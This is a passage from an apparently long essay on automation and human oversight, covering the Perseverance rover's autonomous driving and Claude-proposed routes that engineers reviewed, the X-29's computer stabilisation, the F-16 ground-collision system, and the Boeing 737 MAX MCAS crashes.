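Snowdrift Peak, a field of boulders about half a kilometre wide, was a harder test. JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA's Perseverance Do More Science on Mars* (2023) reports that the rover drove 759 metres to cover a straight-line distance of 520 metres. Much of the extra distance came from avoiding rocks that did not show up in the orbital pictures, so planners could not have drawn this path from those pictures alone. The crossing took six sols of autonomous driving. Tyler Del Sesto, one of the rover's planners, estimated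 that Curiosity would probably have needed 12 more sols, though Curiosity has never driven there.

The earlier rovers could also drive themselves, but their operators used this ability for less than 7 percent of the distance. One reason, according to Rankin and colleagues, is that autonomous driving could make Spirit, Opportunity and Curiosity four to ten times slower, because they paused for about two minutes at each step to process their pictures. Damage to Curiosity's wheels and the scientists' sampling priorities also limited the use of autonomous driving.

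Fear of failure probably had an indirect effect, through the design of the software. GESTALT's wide safety margins often left it unable to find a way through rocky ground, and it was not worth switching on where it would keep stopping. Perseverance has a second computer for processing images, so it can usually plan while driving. According to Maimone and colleagues' figures, up to December 2025 it averaged 93 metres an hour when it found its own way and 82 when it followed a path from Earth. This may be partly because people take over on the hardest ground, but autonomy no longer slows the rover down.

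### Keeping track of position

Perseverance has also had to stop on long drives because its estimate of its own position becomes less accurate as it moves. The rover measures its movement by comparing successive pictures of the ground, a method called visual odometry, and the small errors in each measurement add up. Operators draw keep-out zones on maps made from orbit, so the software has to leave more room around a zone as the rover's position becomes less certain.

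Rankin and colleagues report that in the 2022 campaign, the rover had to pass through a narrow gap between two craters, each marked as a keep-out zone. After 470 metres, its position was so uncertain that no path was sure to miss both zones, so it stopped. The operators had expected this and could compare new pictures from the rover with the orbital map, correct its estimated position and let it drive on.

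Perseverance can now make this correction itself, using a method called global localisation. Maimone and colleagues describe the method's first complete use on Mars, on 2 February 2026. After driving 159 metres, the rover took five pairs of pictures. Its software converted them into a view from above and matched it to an orbital map that the team had sent in December. The matching runs on a commercial processor originally installed to communicate with the mission's small helicopter. This processor is more than 20 times as fast as the main computers, but it has no protection against radiation, and engineers found at least 46 faulty bits in its memory.

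A wrong position could lead the rover into a zone the operators had forbidden, so the team added safeguards. The software avoids memory known to be faulty, and it accepts a result only when two runs agree, normally to within 10 centimetres. On the first day, one run failed a memory check, and the next two gave identical answers. With this software, the rover can drive farther before it needs help from Earth, though people still supply the map and set the forbidden zones.

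### What people keep

Even when the rover drives autonomously, people have already decided most of what it is there to do. Rankin and colleagues describe how a small team plotted the 2022 route weeks ahead, using orbital images at 30 to 60 centimetres per pixel. The daily planners then placed waypoints about 120 metres apart and marked keep-out zones. When they had recent images of the ground around the rover, they often drew the first 30 metres of the path themselves. At the start of each shift, an analyst reviewed the latest data and decided whether it was safe to drive again. In the terms used earlier, people were in the loop when planning each drive but out of the loop while the rover carried it out.

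The analyst judges the outcome of a drive but can't review each choice the rover made, because the link to Earth can't carry all the pictures. The rover takes about one pair per metre, or over 250 megabytes in a 200-metre drive. The team normally retrieves every fifth pair, the last few, and any that might explain a fault. This works because a bad choice tends to leave evidence, such as a slipping wheel or an unexpected detour.

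The rover now also makes some scientific choices. Verma and colleagues describe a system called AEGIS, which searches wide-angle pictures for rocks and picks targets for SuperCam, an instrument that analyses minerals at a scale of millimetres. It can do this during a long drive or straight after one, before the scientists have seen where the rover has stopped. If AEGIS picks an uninteresting rock, the mission loses a little time and energy, and the scientists can still choose another when the pictures arrive.

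Each rock sample uses up one of Perseverance's 43 sample tubes, and by the spring of 2025 only eight remained. The scientists worried that they might fill the last tube and then find a much better rock. According to Maimone and colleagues, they asked the engineers for a way to empty a tube that the rover had not yet sealed, and the engineers provided one that May. People still choose which rocks to sample, but they can now discard a sample if its tube is unsealed.

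Two drilling decisions in 2025 show why it would be hard to replace the team with a formula. The engineers could estimate the risk each time, but somebody had to decide how much the rock was worth. In March the scientists were very interested in a rock called Great Mountain, though it was more uneven than the engineers' guidelines allowed. The team accepted the risk that the drill would slip, and it slipped before exposing a useful surface. In July the team tried a rock so small that it was likely to turn under the drill, after the engineers concluded that the worst outcome would be an interrupted operation, not damage to the rover. The rock did move, but the drill had already gone deep enough for the instruments to examine it.

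People also set the limits that AutoNav works within. When Perseverance landed, the software could not plan a path across ground that tilted by more than 16 degrees. Engineers had based this limit on a test rover's worst performance in pure sand. The limit suited the crater floor, but in the spring of 2024 the rover reached steeper and rockier ground and could not use AutoNav at all for two months. The software's conservative limits were now hindering the mission, but it was not authorized to relax them.

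Engineers reviewed the limits and ran thousands of simulations. Verma reports that the team raised the tilt limit to 24 degrees and reduced the required clearance under the rover's belly to 20 centimetres. The software update reached the rover in August 2025, more than a year after the rover stalled. Testing caused part of the delay. The full-size copy of the rover on Earth was missing some motors that had gone to another experiment, so the team sent the update with some new features switched off until it could test them.

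Operators occasionally override a safeguard for a single drive. In late 2024 Perseverance crossed a 75-metre stretch so featureless that visual odometry repeatedly failed, ending two drives early. For the third drive, the team switched off the rule that had stopped the rover and instead required only one successful measurement every 20 metres. The engineers knew from the design that the rover could free itself even after turning its wheels for 20 metres without moving forward, and the earlier drives had shown that the ground was firm. The rule was sound in general, but it took people with knowledge from outside the software to recognise that it was unnecessary there.

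Operators can also misjudge terrain. In September 2024 they expected an easy climb up a slope called Summerland Trail because it looked like ground that rovers had crossed before. The surface was so loose that the wheels slipped and many drives failed. Neither the operators nor the software had predicted the slip from the pictures. The planners then noticed rocks showing through on the northern side, where the ground might be firmer, and got the rover there partly by driving it across the slope and backwards.

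### The drives that Claude planned

In December 2025, JPL tried automating part of the operators' job. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December, along waypoints that Claude, a generative AI model, had proposed. Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes the work in *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*.

JPL's engineers gave Claude data and guidance from years of rover driving. Claude analysed orbital pictures and slope data to find features such as boulder fields and sand ripples. It built a route from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its draft, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language. The engineers tested the commands on a simulated copy of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables for problems. They also reviewed the route and made what Anthropic calls minor changes before sending it to Mars.

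Claude drafted the route "without the input of human route planners", according to JPL's announcement, but engineers had the final say on what the rover received. In the four-stage model, Claude analysed information and recommended an action, which is decision support at about level four of the ten-level scale. Once the rover set off, AutoNav chose the path between waypoints without human approval, so the drive used both decision support and autonomous control.

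In one change, the engineers divided the route more precisely through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on either side. Claude had worked from orbital pictures, while the engineers also had pictures from the ground, which showed the ripples more clearly. If Claude had overlooked a boulder, AutoNav would probably have steered around it. Sand is more dangerous because AutoNav judges terrain mainly by its shape. The rover Spirit got stuck in sand in 2009 and never got free.

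The human review also added little work and did not keep the rover waiting, because the team already runs the simulation every day and prepares its plans hours before a drive. The engineers estimate that using Claude could halve the time spent on route planning, which would help a robotics team that lost 25 members between September 2024 and December 2025 and replaced only 40 percent of them. But the estimate is based on only two drives so far, and Anthropic, which reports it, has an interest in the result. A better test would have Claude and experienced planners draw routes over the same ground, then compare the time each took and the number of errors that reviewers found. In October 2026 Verma said the team was still exploring generative AI as a way to propose routes for AutoNav to follow.

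## Aircraft stabilisation and trim: control faster than a pilot can react

Perseverance moves slowly enough for a person to steer, but its operators are too far away to do so in real time. Some aircraft motions develop too fast for even the pilot on board to correct, so on many fighters computers make these corrections dozens of times a second without anyone's approval.

### Four jobs that make up flying

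When a gust lifts an airliner's nose, stabilisation moves the control surfaces, the hinged or pivoting parts of the wings and tail, within a fraction of a second to stop the nose from rising further. As the aircraft burns fuel, its balance shifts, and trim changes the steady control setting over seconds or minutes so that nobody has to keep pushing on the controls. The autopilot holds the heading and altitude that the crew has chosen, and the flight management software works out the route.

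A pilot can usually take over the slower jobs. If the flight management software fails, she can read a chart, and if the autopilot fails, she can hold the heading by hand. But she cannot react fast enough to take over stabilisation in an aircraft that would tumble within a second without it.

The X-29, an experimental American jet with forward-swept wings that first flew in December 1984, shows why engineers separate fast control tasks from slow ones. *X-29A Aircraft Structural Loads Flight Testing* (Sims, McCrosson and colleagues, 1989) describes a fast inner loop that stabilised the aircraft's pitch and a slower outer loop that trimmed it for the least drag. The software held tables of the best position for the canards, the small wings ahead of the main ones, at each speed, altitude and angle to the airflow. Flaps on the main wings moved until the canards' average position was close to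 the table's value. If those flaps reached their limit, another pair near the tail took over. The outer loop had to be slow because quick trim changes would have interfered with stabilisation.

*Dynamics and Controls Flight Testing of the X-29A Airplane* (Gera, 1986) attributes pilots' excellent ratings for the approach to landing largely to the automatic trim, which spared them from adjusting their pressure on the stick whenever the speed changed. But if they began to level out slightly too early, the aircraft floated above the runway and they had to push the stick forward repeatedly, which most of them disliked. Trim acts slowly, but it can do far more harm than this, as it did on the Boeing 737 MAX.

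### Why designers gave up static stability

Most aircraft partly stabilise themselves, much as a weather vane turns back into the wind. When a gust raises the nose, the wings and tail produce extra lift, which acts as if it were concentrated at a single point, called the neutral point. If the neutral point is behind the centre of gravity, the extra lift pushes the nose back down. Engineers call this static stability and measure it by the static margin, which is the distance between the two points as a percentage of the wing's average width from front to back. If the neutral point is ahead of the centre of gravity, the margin is negative and the extra lift pushes the nose up further.

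NASA (2021) explains in a fact sheet on the X-29 that conventional, statically stable aircraft balance the lift on the wing with a downward load on the tail, which adds drag. A very stable aircraft is also harder to point in a new direction, which is a serious drawback in a fighter.

Designers began by giving up a little stability. According to Gera, a research version of the F-16 had a static margin of −8 percent, and HiMAT, an unmanned research aircraft, had one of −5 percent. He puts the X-29's at nearly −40 percent and writes that the aircraft "seemed like a reversed weather vane" as the team prepared for its first flight. Sims and colleagues give the X-29's margin as −35 percent at subsonic speeds and attribute the instability to the canards, without which the airframe would have been neutrally stable. At supersonic speeds, the aircraft was neutrally stable with the canards.

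### How much delay is too much

Let *x* be the angle by which the nose is off target. In an unstable aircraft, this error grows at a rate proportional to its size, *dx/dt = px*, where a larger *p* means faster growth. The error doubles every *ln 2 / p* seconds, where *ln 2* is about 0.69.

Now add a pilot or computer that pushes back in proportion to the error as it was *τ* seconds earlier:

*dx/dt = p·x(t) − k·x(t − τ)*

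Here *k* is the strength of the correction. It must be at least as large as *p*, because a weaker correction could not cancel the growth from a constant error.

Suppose *k* equals *p*. The right-hand side is then *p* times the change in *x* over the last *τ* seconds. If the nose is drifting at a steady rate *v*, that change is *vτ*, and the equation gives a new drift rate of *pτv*. The drift continues indefinitely at the same rate if *pτ* is 1, and gets faster if *pτ* is more than 1. If *pτ* is less than 1, the drift slows to a stop, and a slightly stronger correction will bring the nose back to its target.

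Making the correction much stronger cannot stabilise the aircraft when *pτ* is more than 1, because the controller keeps pushing after the error has gone and produces larger and larger swings. These swings start to grow when *k* exceeds *p / cos θ*, where *θ* is an angle in radians, between zero and a right angle, that satisfies *tan θ = θ / (pτ)*. Since the tangent of such an angle is larger than the angle, no solution exists unless *pτ* is below 1. As *pτ* approaches 1, *θ* falls to zero and the range of workable corrections shrinks to nothing.

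The condition *pτ < 1* means that the delay must last less than about 1.44 times as long as the error takes to double. Cummings gives the lag between nerve and muscle as half a second. For a person with that delay, the error must take at least 0.35 seconds to double.

Anticipation raises this limit. A pilot who also responds to how fast the nose is moving can, in theory, cope with *pτ* up to 2. A controller that knew exactly how the aircraft would respond, and kept track of its own recent commands, could in theory tolerate any delay. But no controller can anticipate a gust it has not yet measured. If errors double every 140 milliseconds, a gust's effect grows about twelvefold in half a second. By then the control surfaces may be unable to push hard enough to reverse it.

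### What people can manage

In 1966, Jex, McDonnel and Phatak devised the critical tracking task to measure the limit directly. *The Effect of Field-of-View on the Manual Control of Visually Simulated Aircraft* (Kneller, 1986) describes the task. A person used a stick to keep a horizontal line in the middle of a screen, and the line drifted away from the centre according to the equation. The value of *p* rose until the person lost control, quickly at first to avoid tiring them, then at about a quarter of that rate near the limit. Small random errors in the person's own movements were enough to set the line moving, so the experimenters did not need to disturb it.

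After a few attempts, people lost control when *p* reached about 5 per second. After 170 attempts over a month, they lost control at an average of 6.5, give or take 0.7. If they lost control exactly when *pτ* reached 1, their delays were about 200 milliseconds at first and 154 after training. Their true delays were probably slightly shorter, because nobody corrects with perfect consistency. Making the stick up to a hundred times more sensitive had little effect, so the limit seems to come mostly from the person rather than the equipment.

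Sims and colleagues report a predicted doubling time of about 140 milliseconds for the X-29, flying low and close to the speed of sound, if its flight control system failed completely. That makes *p* about 4.95 per second. The table shows how strong a correction could be at different delays. The 50-millisecond delay for an automatic system is invented.

| Who or what makes the correction | Delay | *pτ* | Corrections that work, as a multiple of *p* |
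|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic system | 50 ms | 0.25 | 1 to 5.7 |
| Trained person in the tracking task | 154 ms | 0.76 | 1 to 1.5 |
| Beginner in the tracking task | 200 ms | 0.99 | 1 to 1.02 |
| Person with a half-second lag | 500 ms | 2.5 | None |

On these numbers, a trained person might just manage to control an aircraft this unstable in a laboratory test, with one line to watch, no other work and warning of when the test would start. A pilot in flight would also have to navigate and land, and the machinery that moves the control surfaces would add delay.

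Engineers also avoid working so close to a limit. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a loop with a delay of *T* seconds cannot in practice respond to changes faster than *1/T*, and *0.6/T* is a more reasonable limit. That rule is about speed of response, but applying the same caution to *pτ* would require a total delay below about 120 milliseconds for the X-29, which even the trained subjects did not achieve.

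Once the computers had stabilised the X-29, its pilots could tolerate much more delay. Gera's team approximated the aircraft's response to the stick with a simpler model and estimated a delay of over 200 milliseconds. No pilot complained of a delay, even when flying in close formation. A similar delay in the stabilising inner loop would have made the aircraft almost impossible to control.

Faster computers ease the limit but don't remove it. Stein (1989), in *Respect the Unstable*, drew control engineers' attention to an old result by Hendrik Bode. A feedback loop that suppresses disturbances at some frequencies must amplify them at others, and instability makes this trade-off worse. Stein showed that the X-29's instability and the speed of its hardware limited how robust any controller for it could be. The aircraft flew with smaller margins for error than the usual specifications required.

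### What takes the place of the pilot's judgement

The X-29's computers could adjust its control surfaces up to 40 times a second, according to NASA. Nobody could review commands at that rate, so the engineers had to build in protection against faulty computers, changing flight conditions and excessive manoeuvres.

The usual protection against a faulty computer is redundancy with voting. Three computers work out the same command, and if one disagrees, the system follows the other two. If a second computer fails, voting can't show which of the remaining two is faulty. Each of the X-29's three digital computers therefore had an analogue backup, and the backups used separate sensors. Sims and colleagues describe the backup mode as a way to "get home" that was too simple for aggressive manoeuvres.

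Redundancy makes total failure rare when the computers fail independently. If each of the three fails once in 1,000 hours, an invented figure, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Hobbs and Li give a catastrophic fault rate of about one in a billion as the requirement for civil aircraft electronics, and regulators normally count this per hour of flight. But three computers that run the same faulty program may all compute the same wrong command, which will then win the vote. A backup that works differently, like the X-29's, gives some protection against this.

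A control surface has more effect in faster air. At twice the speed, the same movement produces roughly four times the force, so a correction that works at low speed could cause violent swings at high speed. The X-29's software adjusted its gains, which set how strongly it responded, according to speed, altitude and angle to the airflow. This method, called gain scheduling, replaces some of what a pilot does by feel, but it depends on accurate sensors. A false airspeed reading would make the software select the wrong gain.

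The software also limited how sharply the pilot could manoeuvre in each flight condition. Sims and colleagues say this gave the structure some protection, provided the system worked as expected and the engineers had predicted the loads correctly. The load predictions were a real concern, since the team found several loads in flight that it had predicted badly or not at all. The team also had only one airframe for both ground tests and flying, so it tested the structure only to its design limit on the ground. In flight it allowed only 80 percent of the design load, which meant 6.4 g instead of 8 g below the speed of sound.

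People set these limits and decided when to widen them. According to Gera, the team simulated the whole mission before each flight, including failures, to test the equipment and how the pilot and control room would react. In flight, the pilot moved the stick back and forth at increasing speed, and engineers used the aircraft's response to calculate how close it was to instability. If the results differed unexpectedly from the predictions, the team stopped expanding the flight envelope until it understood why.

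In the early flights the measured response matched the prediction closely, to within about 1.5 decibels in strength and 3 degrees in timing. Gera notes that a 25 percent error in the strength of the correction was hard to see in a plot of the aircraft's movement but much easier in this test. Analysing the results took so long that the aircraft averaged only about two flights a week. The system worked almost perfectly, so the predicted 140-millisecond doubling never occurred in flight.

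That record is reassuring, but it can't show that a design meets a standard of one catastrophe in a billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need more than 300 years to fly a billion hours. So regulators have to rely on analysis of how the system works and how its parts fail, and use flight tests to check that analysis.

### Taking over from the pilot at the last moment

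The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System instead guards against failures by the pilot, who can become disoriented, fixate on a target or lose consciousness in a hard turn. It intervenes only after a pilot would normally have acted.

In a simplified example, a fighter dives at 30 degrees and 250 metres a second, losing 125 metres of height every second. A five-g pull-up would use roughly 210 metres, ignoring the time needed to roll level and build up the pull. If the pilot takes two seconds to notice the danger and respond, the danger would have to be apparent by a height of about 460 metres. Software that continually predicts the pull-up can wait until the aircraft is at 210 metres plus a safety margin.

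Waiting this long matters because fighter pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose. A system that pulled up at 460 metres would ruin an attack run that the pilot had under control. Hobbs and Li report that frequent false alarms lead people to turn automation off, and that one pilot in a study thought a single mistake by an automatic ground-avoidance system would probably be enough to make pilots do so. A system can't prevent collisions once it is turned off, which helps explain why the designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering. The ranking implies that they would rather miss some collisions than interrupt pilots who are in control.

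The late trigger also makes authority much less of an issue than it would be for a system that steered throughout the flight. By the time the system acts, the pilot has already missed the chance to pull up, and waiting for approval would mean a crash. *W* is therefore enormous, while a mistaken pull-up loses a few seconds of a mission.

Counts of avoided accidents are often doubtful because nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. The figure of 13 pilots saved is more convincing than most because the system acts only when the ground is very close and the pilot has not pulled up. A full assessment would also need the number of unnecessary pull-ups and the number of crashes the system failed to prevent. The design took more than three decades of research and uses no machine learning.

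### Controllers that learn from data

Machine learning could produce controllers that outperform hand-designed ones. Hobbs and Li cite racing drones whose controllers, trained by reinforcement learning, beat human experts. In reinforcement learning, software improves by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. The obstacle to using learned controllers in passenger aircraft is showing that they are safe enough.

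Nisar Ahmed, an aerospace engineer at the University of Colorado Boulder, told Aerospace America that engineers built older autonomous systems mainly around the vehicle's physics and what would keep it stable. Machine learning instead finds a function that turns one set of data into another, and people can use the result without fully understanding it. For the X-29, engineers could calculate how much stronger or later a correction could be before the aircraft became unstable, then measure those limits in flight. A neural network has no comparably simple gain to check, and its response may change sharply between two tested conditions.

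Redundancy also helps less with learned systems, because copies of the same network share its mistakes. Hobbs and Li warn that these systems can fail catastrophically in unfamiliar ways, and that redundancy may not be the best remedy.

Aviation guidance on machine learning is most developed for tasks where the trained network stays fixed and engineers can compare its output with known answers. EASA, the European aviation regulator, worked with the Swiss company Daedalean on two early reports on design assurance for neural networks. Hobbs and Li say that such roadmaps have mostly covered perception, such as recognising objects in camera images, and that reinforcement learning still needs its own criteria. In 2025 AIAA still listed the assurance of learned components among the field's gaps and advised designers to weigh the benefits of machine learning against the difficulty of verifying and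 maintaining it.

Hobbs and Li think run-time assurance is the most likely route to certification in the near term. The ground-collision system already has this structure, with the pilot as the controller that nobody can fully verify and a simple program as the monitor. A neural network could take the pilot's place, and certifiers would then mainly need to verify the monitor and its recovery manoeuvre, as the rover's engineers did with the check that approves each path. ASTM, a standards organisation, has published a recommended practice for such monitors on unmanned aircraft, which Hobbs and Li describe as the first certification recommendations for run-time assurance.

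Run-time assurance probably suits slower flight tasks better than stabilisation. A monitor that watches a learned route planner may have minutes to reject a bad route and substitute a safe one. Suppose a bad command from a learned controller left the nose of an aircraft like the X-29 one degree off target, and the control surfaces could recover from an error of up to eight degrees. With the error doubling every 140 milliseconds, the monitor would have 0.42 seconds to detect the fault, switch to a backup controller and start the recovery. The backup would also have to stabilise the aircraft by itself, so engineers would still need to design and verify a conventional controller.

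## The Boeing 737 MAX: automatic trim that acted on a false reading

In two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX airliner, automatic trim pushed the nose down repeatedly because of a false reading from one sensor. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa in March 2019. All 346 people on the two aircraft died. Trim changes an aircraft's balance slowly, which should give the pilot time to notice a mistake and take over. That makes it seem safer to automate than stabilisation, but the crashes are strong evidence that acting slowly is not enough to make it safe.

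### What MCAS did

The trim function was called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX is an older 737 design with larger engines. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the American accident investigator NTSB, these engines and their housings tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. A wing stalls, or loses lift, if this angle gets too large, so regulators do not allow the control column to become easier to pull as a stall approaches. MCAS trimmed the nose down to meet this rule. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) on the Lion Air crash, by the Indonesian investigator KNKT, Boeing also needed MCAS to make the MAX handle enough like earlier 737s that their pilots could switch to it without simulator training.

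MCAS pivoted the whole horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pulling the control column moves only the elevators, the hinged panels at the stabiliser's rear edge. If the stabiliser is far enough out of position, a pilot can't hold the nose up with the column alone.

MCAS acted only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. If the measured angle of attack passed a threshold, it trimmed the nose down at about 0.27 degrees a second, and it reversed the movement once the angle fell. Pilots could stop or reverse this movement at any time with the trim switches on the control wheel. But using the switches also reset MCAS, and if the measured angle was still too high five seconds later, it trimmed the nose down again.

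Boeing first limited each activation to 0.6 degrees of stabiliser movement. It later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees because flight tests showed that MCAS needed to move the stabiliser further at low speeds. The stabiliser could move at most 4.2 degrees in the nose-down direction, so two uncorrected activations could now move it that far, instead of seven. If a pilot only tapped the switches between the two activations, the stabiliser would reach its nose-down limit in a little over 20 seconds. MCAS could activate any number of times.

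On each flight, MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. When that sensor works, lowering the nose reduces the measured angle until MCAS stops correcting. On the Lion Air flight, the sensor in use read about 21 degrees too high, at one point showing 18 degrees while the other showed −3. Lowering the nose could not bring such a reading below the threshold, so MCAS kept correcting.

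### Lion Air 610

Lion Air's engineers had fitted the faulty sensor the day before the crash. KNKT concluded that a repair company had most likely calibrated it wrongly. The first crew to fly with it, from Denpasar to Jakarta, had the same problem as the crew that crashed. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped them by warning that the aircraft was diving. After 3 minutes and 40 seconds, and 12 activations of MCAS, they worked out that they should flip the two cutout switches that disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. They then trimmed by hand with a wheel and flew on to Jakarta. But the captain did not mention the uncommanded trim or the cutout switches in his log entry, and the next crew took off without knowing about either.

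On the flight that crashed, the captain's control column began to shake at lift-off to warn of a stall, and it shook for most of the flight. The crew also got warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit, but no warning that the readings from the angle-of-attack sensors differed. Boeing had intended every MAX to have this warning, but a software error left it working only on aircraft with an optional indicator, which about 20 percent of airlines had chosen. Boeing found the error in 2017, decided it did not affect safety, and scheduled the correction for 2020.

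MCAS first acted when the crew retracted the flaps, two minutes after lift-off. They soon extended the flaps again, which disabled MCAS, but nothing in the cockpit indicated this, and they retracted the flaps again three minutes later. Over the next five minutes MCAS trimmed the nose down 21 times, and the captain trimmed it back up each time. The flight data suggest that his switches moved the stabiliser at about 0.2 degrees a second, so undoing MCAS's trim took him longer than MCAS had taken to apply it. Meanwhile the first officer searched for and then read the unreliable-airspeed checklist, and air traffic control gave the crew eight heading changes.

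The captain then handed control to the first officer without mentioning how much he had been trimming. In the last 54 seconds of the recording, MCAS trimmed the nose down for about 24 seconds and the first officer trimmed it up for about ten. He was eventually pulling on the column with 103 pounds of force, above the regulatory limit of 75, but could not stop the dive.

### Ethiopian 302

After the first crash, Boeing and the FAA warned airlines about the danger and told them how to respond. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that regulators ordered airlines to pass Boeing's instructions to their pilots but did not require formal training.

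Four months later, the left sensor's reading on flight 302 jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after lift-off, 59 degrees above the right sensor's. According to the NTSB, an object, most likely a bird, had knocked off the left sensor's vane. MCAS trimmed the nose down for nine seconds, and the captain reversed only part of the movement. After a second activation, the crew flipped the cutout switches, following the instructions. This stopped MCAS but also disconnected the pilots' own electric trim while the aircraft was still badly out of balance, so they had to keep pulling on the column. About 32 seconds before impact, they apparently switched the electric trim back on and made two brief corrections. Five seconds later, MCAS acted again, and the aircraft dived into the ground.

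Investigators disagree about how much the crew contributed. The Ethiopian investigators named MCAS as the single probable cause and called its activation "unrecoverable" in their final report, which Fear of Landing quotes in *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302*. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was part of the cause but told them the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures, Aviation Week reports. Both countries had an interest in the answer, since Boeing is American and Ethiopian Airlines is state-owned.

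The earlier Lion Air flight supports the NTSB's view that a crew could recover, but it also shows how much the outcome depended on who was in the cockpit. A single sensor fault should not make an airliner's safety depend on which pilots are flying. The NTSB itself had written in 2019 that designers should limit the consequences of human error.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Boeing knew that MCAS could activate by mistake. In its safety assessment, the company rated this failure "major", the second-lowest of four severity levels, because it expected pilots to handle the problem. Following FAA guidance, Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds, trim away the force on the column, and carry out any emergency procedure they were supposed to know by heart. The table compares these assumptions with what the three crews did.

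| Assumption | Lion Air, previous flight | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respond within three seconds | Pulled the column within two to three seconds | Pulled the column within two seconds, but did not trim until MCAS had run for ten | First trimmed about 12 seconds after MCAS started |
| Trim away the force on the column | Not consistently | The captain mostly did, but the first officer did not | Only partly |
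| Recognise a runaway stabiliser and cut the electric trim | After 3 minutes and 40 seconds | Never | Yes, but with the aircraft still out of balance |

The three-second figure was reasonable for a first reaction to a heavy column. Working out the cause took far longer, partly because pilots had learned to recognise a runaway stabiliser, which typically keeps moving. MCAS stopped when the pilot trimmed and started again five seconds later. Judging by the first Lion Air crew, pilots needed over three minutes to diagnose a fault that could move the stabiliser to its limit in less than half a minute.

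Boeing's simulator tests could not have revealed this, because the engineers moved the stabiliser directly instead of feeding in a false sensor reading. The test pilots therefore did not face the shaking column or the conflicting speeds and altitudes. KNKT says Boeing never simulated the full 2.5 degrees of stabiliser movement, while the NTSB reports that pilots reassessed the hazard in a simulator after Boeing expanded MCAS in 2016. Test pilots also discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed a crew would fully correct each one before the next.

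The "major" rating made a single sensor acceptable. According to KNKT, a failure with this rating may occur up to once in 100,000 flight hours. A failure at the next level, "hazardous", may occur only once in 10 million, which usually means using two sensors. That level also requires a more detailed analysis, which would probably have exposed the weakness. The reasoning was close to circular, because Boeing relied on pilots to correct the failure and then used the resulting rating to justify a design that depended on them doing so.

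False readings were rare, but with MCAS on board, each one could become an emergency. KNKT counts 25 stall warnings, mostly caused by these sensors, in 17 years and more than 240 million hours of 737 flights. That is about one in 10 million hours, or three every two years across the fleet.

### The missing conditions and the redesign

Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide for about 20 months. The FAA let it fly again in November 2020, after requiring changes to the software, the manuals and pilot training. The table pairs the main changes with the conditions for safe autonomy that the original design did not meet.

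| Condition | Original design | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sensors | MCAS used one sensor | It compares both, and does not act if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more |
| Limited authority | Up to 2.5 degrees each time, with no limit on repeats | It acts once for each high-angle event, and never by more than a pilot can counter with the column |
| Disclosure to pilots | The manuals did not describe MCAS, and most airlines had no working sensor-disagreement warning | The manuals describe MCAS, and every aircraft has the warning |
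| A realistic way to take over | Pulling the column did not stop MCAS, and pilots moving to the MAX did not practise the runaway procedure | Pilots follow revised checklists and train in a simulator |

When two sensors disagree, comparing them can't show which one is wrong, but the software can respond by doing nothing, because the 737 MAX flies without MCAS. The first Lion Air crew showed this by reaching Jakarta with the electric trim disconnected. The X-29, by contrast, could not fly without its computers.

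If both sensors are wrong in the same way, the pilot can still hold the nose up with the column because the automatic trim's authority is limited. This gives her time to find the fault.

Telling pilots about MCAS would have helped the first crew most. In 2016 Boeing proposed leaving it out of the manual because it worked in the background and, in Boeing's view, needed no new procedure. The FAA agreed, but KNKT found that Boeing and the FAA had not considered a failure like the one that followed. Boeing told the FAA's test pilots about the larger 2.5-degree limit but failed to put it in the safety document that the FAA's flight-control specialists used, and the specialists may never have known about it.

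Telling pilots about MCAS was not enough to save Flight 302. Its crew had instructions and found the right switches, but had no practical way to rebalance the aircraft in time. On earlier 737s, pilots could interrupt nose-down trim by pulling the control column, which was the most instinctive way to stop it. Boeing disabled this for MCAS because MCAS had to trim the nose down while a pilot was pulling.

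The redesign relies less on pilots' skill because a single bad sensor should no longer activate MCAS. But a false reading could still set off competing alarms, shaking the control column and making the speed and altitude readings disagree. The NTSB had asked the FAA to develop standards for systems that tell pilots which problem to deal with first, a harder task than correcting one function.

### Excessive automation or bad engineering

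Shneiderman classes MCAS as excessive automation. He acknowledges that it relied on a single sensor but puts more weight on the designers' confidence. In his account, they believed their system could not fail, so they left it out of the manual and did not train pilots to override it. His reading explains well the secrecy and the disabled column switch, both of which took control away from people who were still responsible for the flight.

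But he is probably wrong about what the designers believed. Boeing had listed accidental activation as a hazard and expected pilots to correct it, so it overestimated the pilots at least as much as the software. The safety case included a human on the loop, but nobody had tested whether that person could correct the problem with all the alarms going off.

The two accident investigators mostly describe poor engineering and weak certification. KNKT concluded that MCAS "was not a fail-safe design", and the NTSB's recommendations concern how manufacturers test their assumptions about pilots. Poor engineering and weak certification explain why Boeing accepted a single sensor, and why a fourfold increase in MCAS's authority did not lead to a new severity rating. This explanation also fits the record of Speed Trim, an automatic function already on 737s that moved the same stabiliser without a comparable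 number of crashes.

The redesign partly supports both readings. MCAS still trims the aircraft without pilot approval, which would be hard to defend if automatic trim were itself the mistake. But two of the main changes gave pilots more information and ensured they could overpower the system, as Shneiderman would recommend. The engineering explanation accounts for more of the facts, because with a second sensor and a firm limit on its authority, MCAS would probably have been safe even if few pilots had heard of it. Better disclosure with the original single sensor would still have required any crew that got a false reading to repeat the first Lion Air crew's recovery, and the crew of flight 302 failed to do so despite having instructions.

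## Ships: stabilisers, trim and steering

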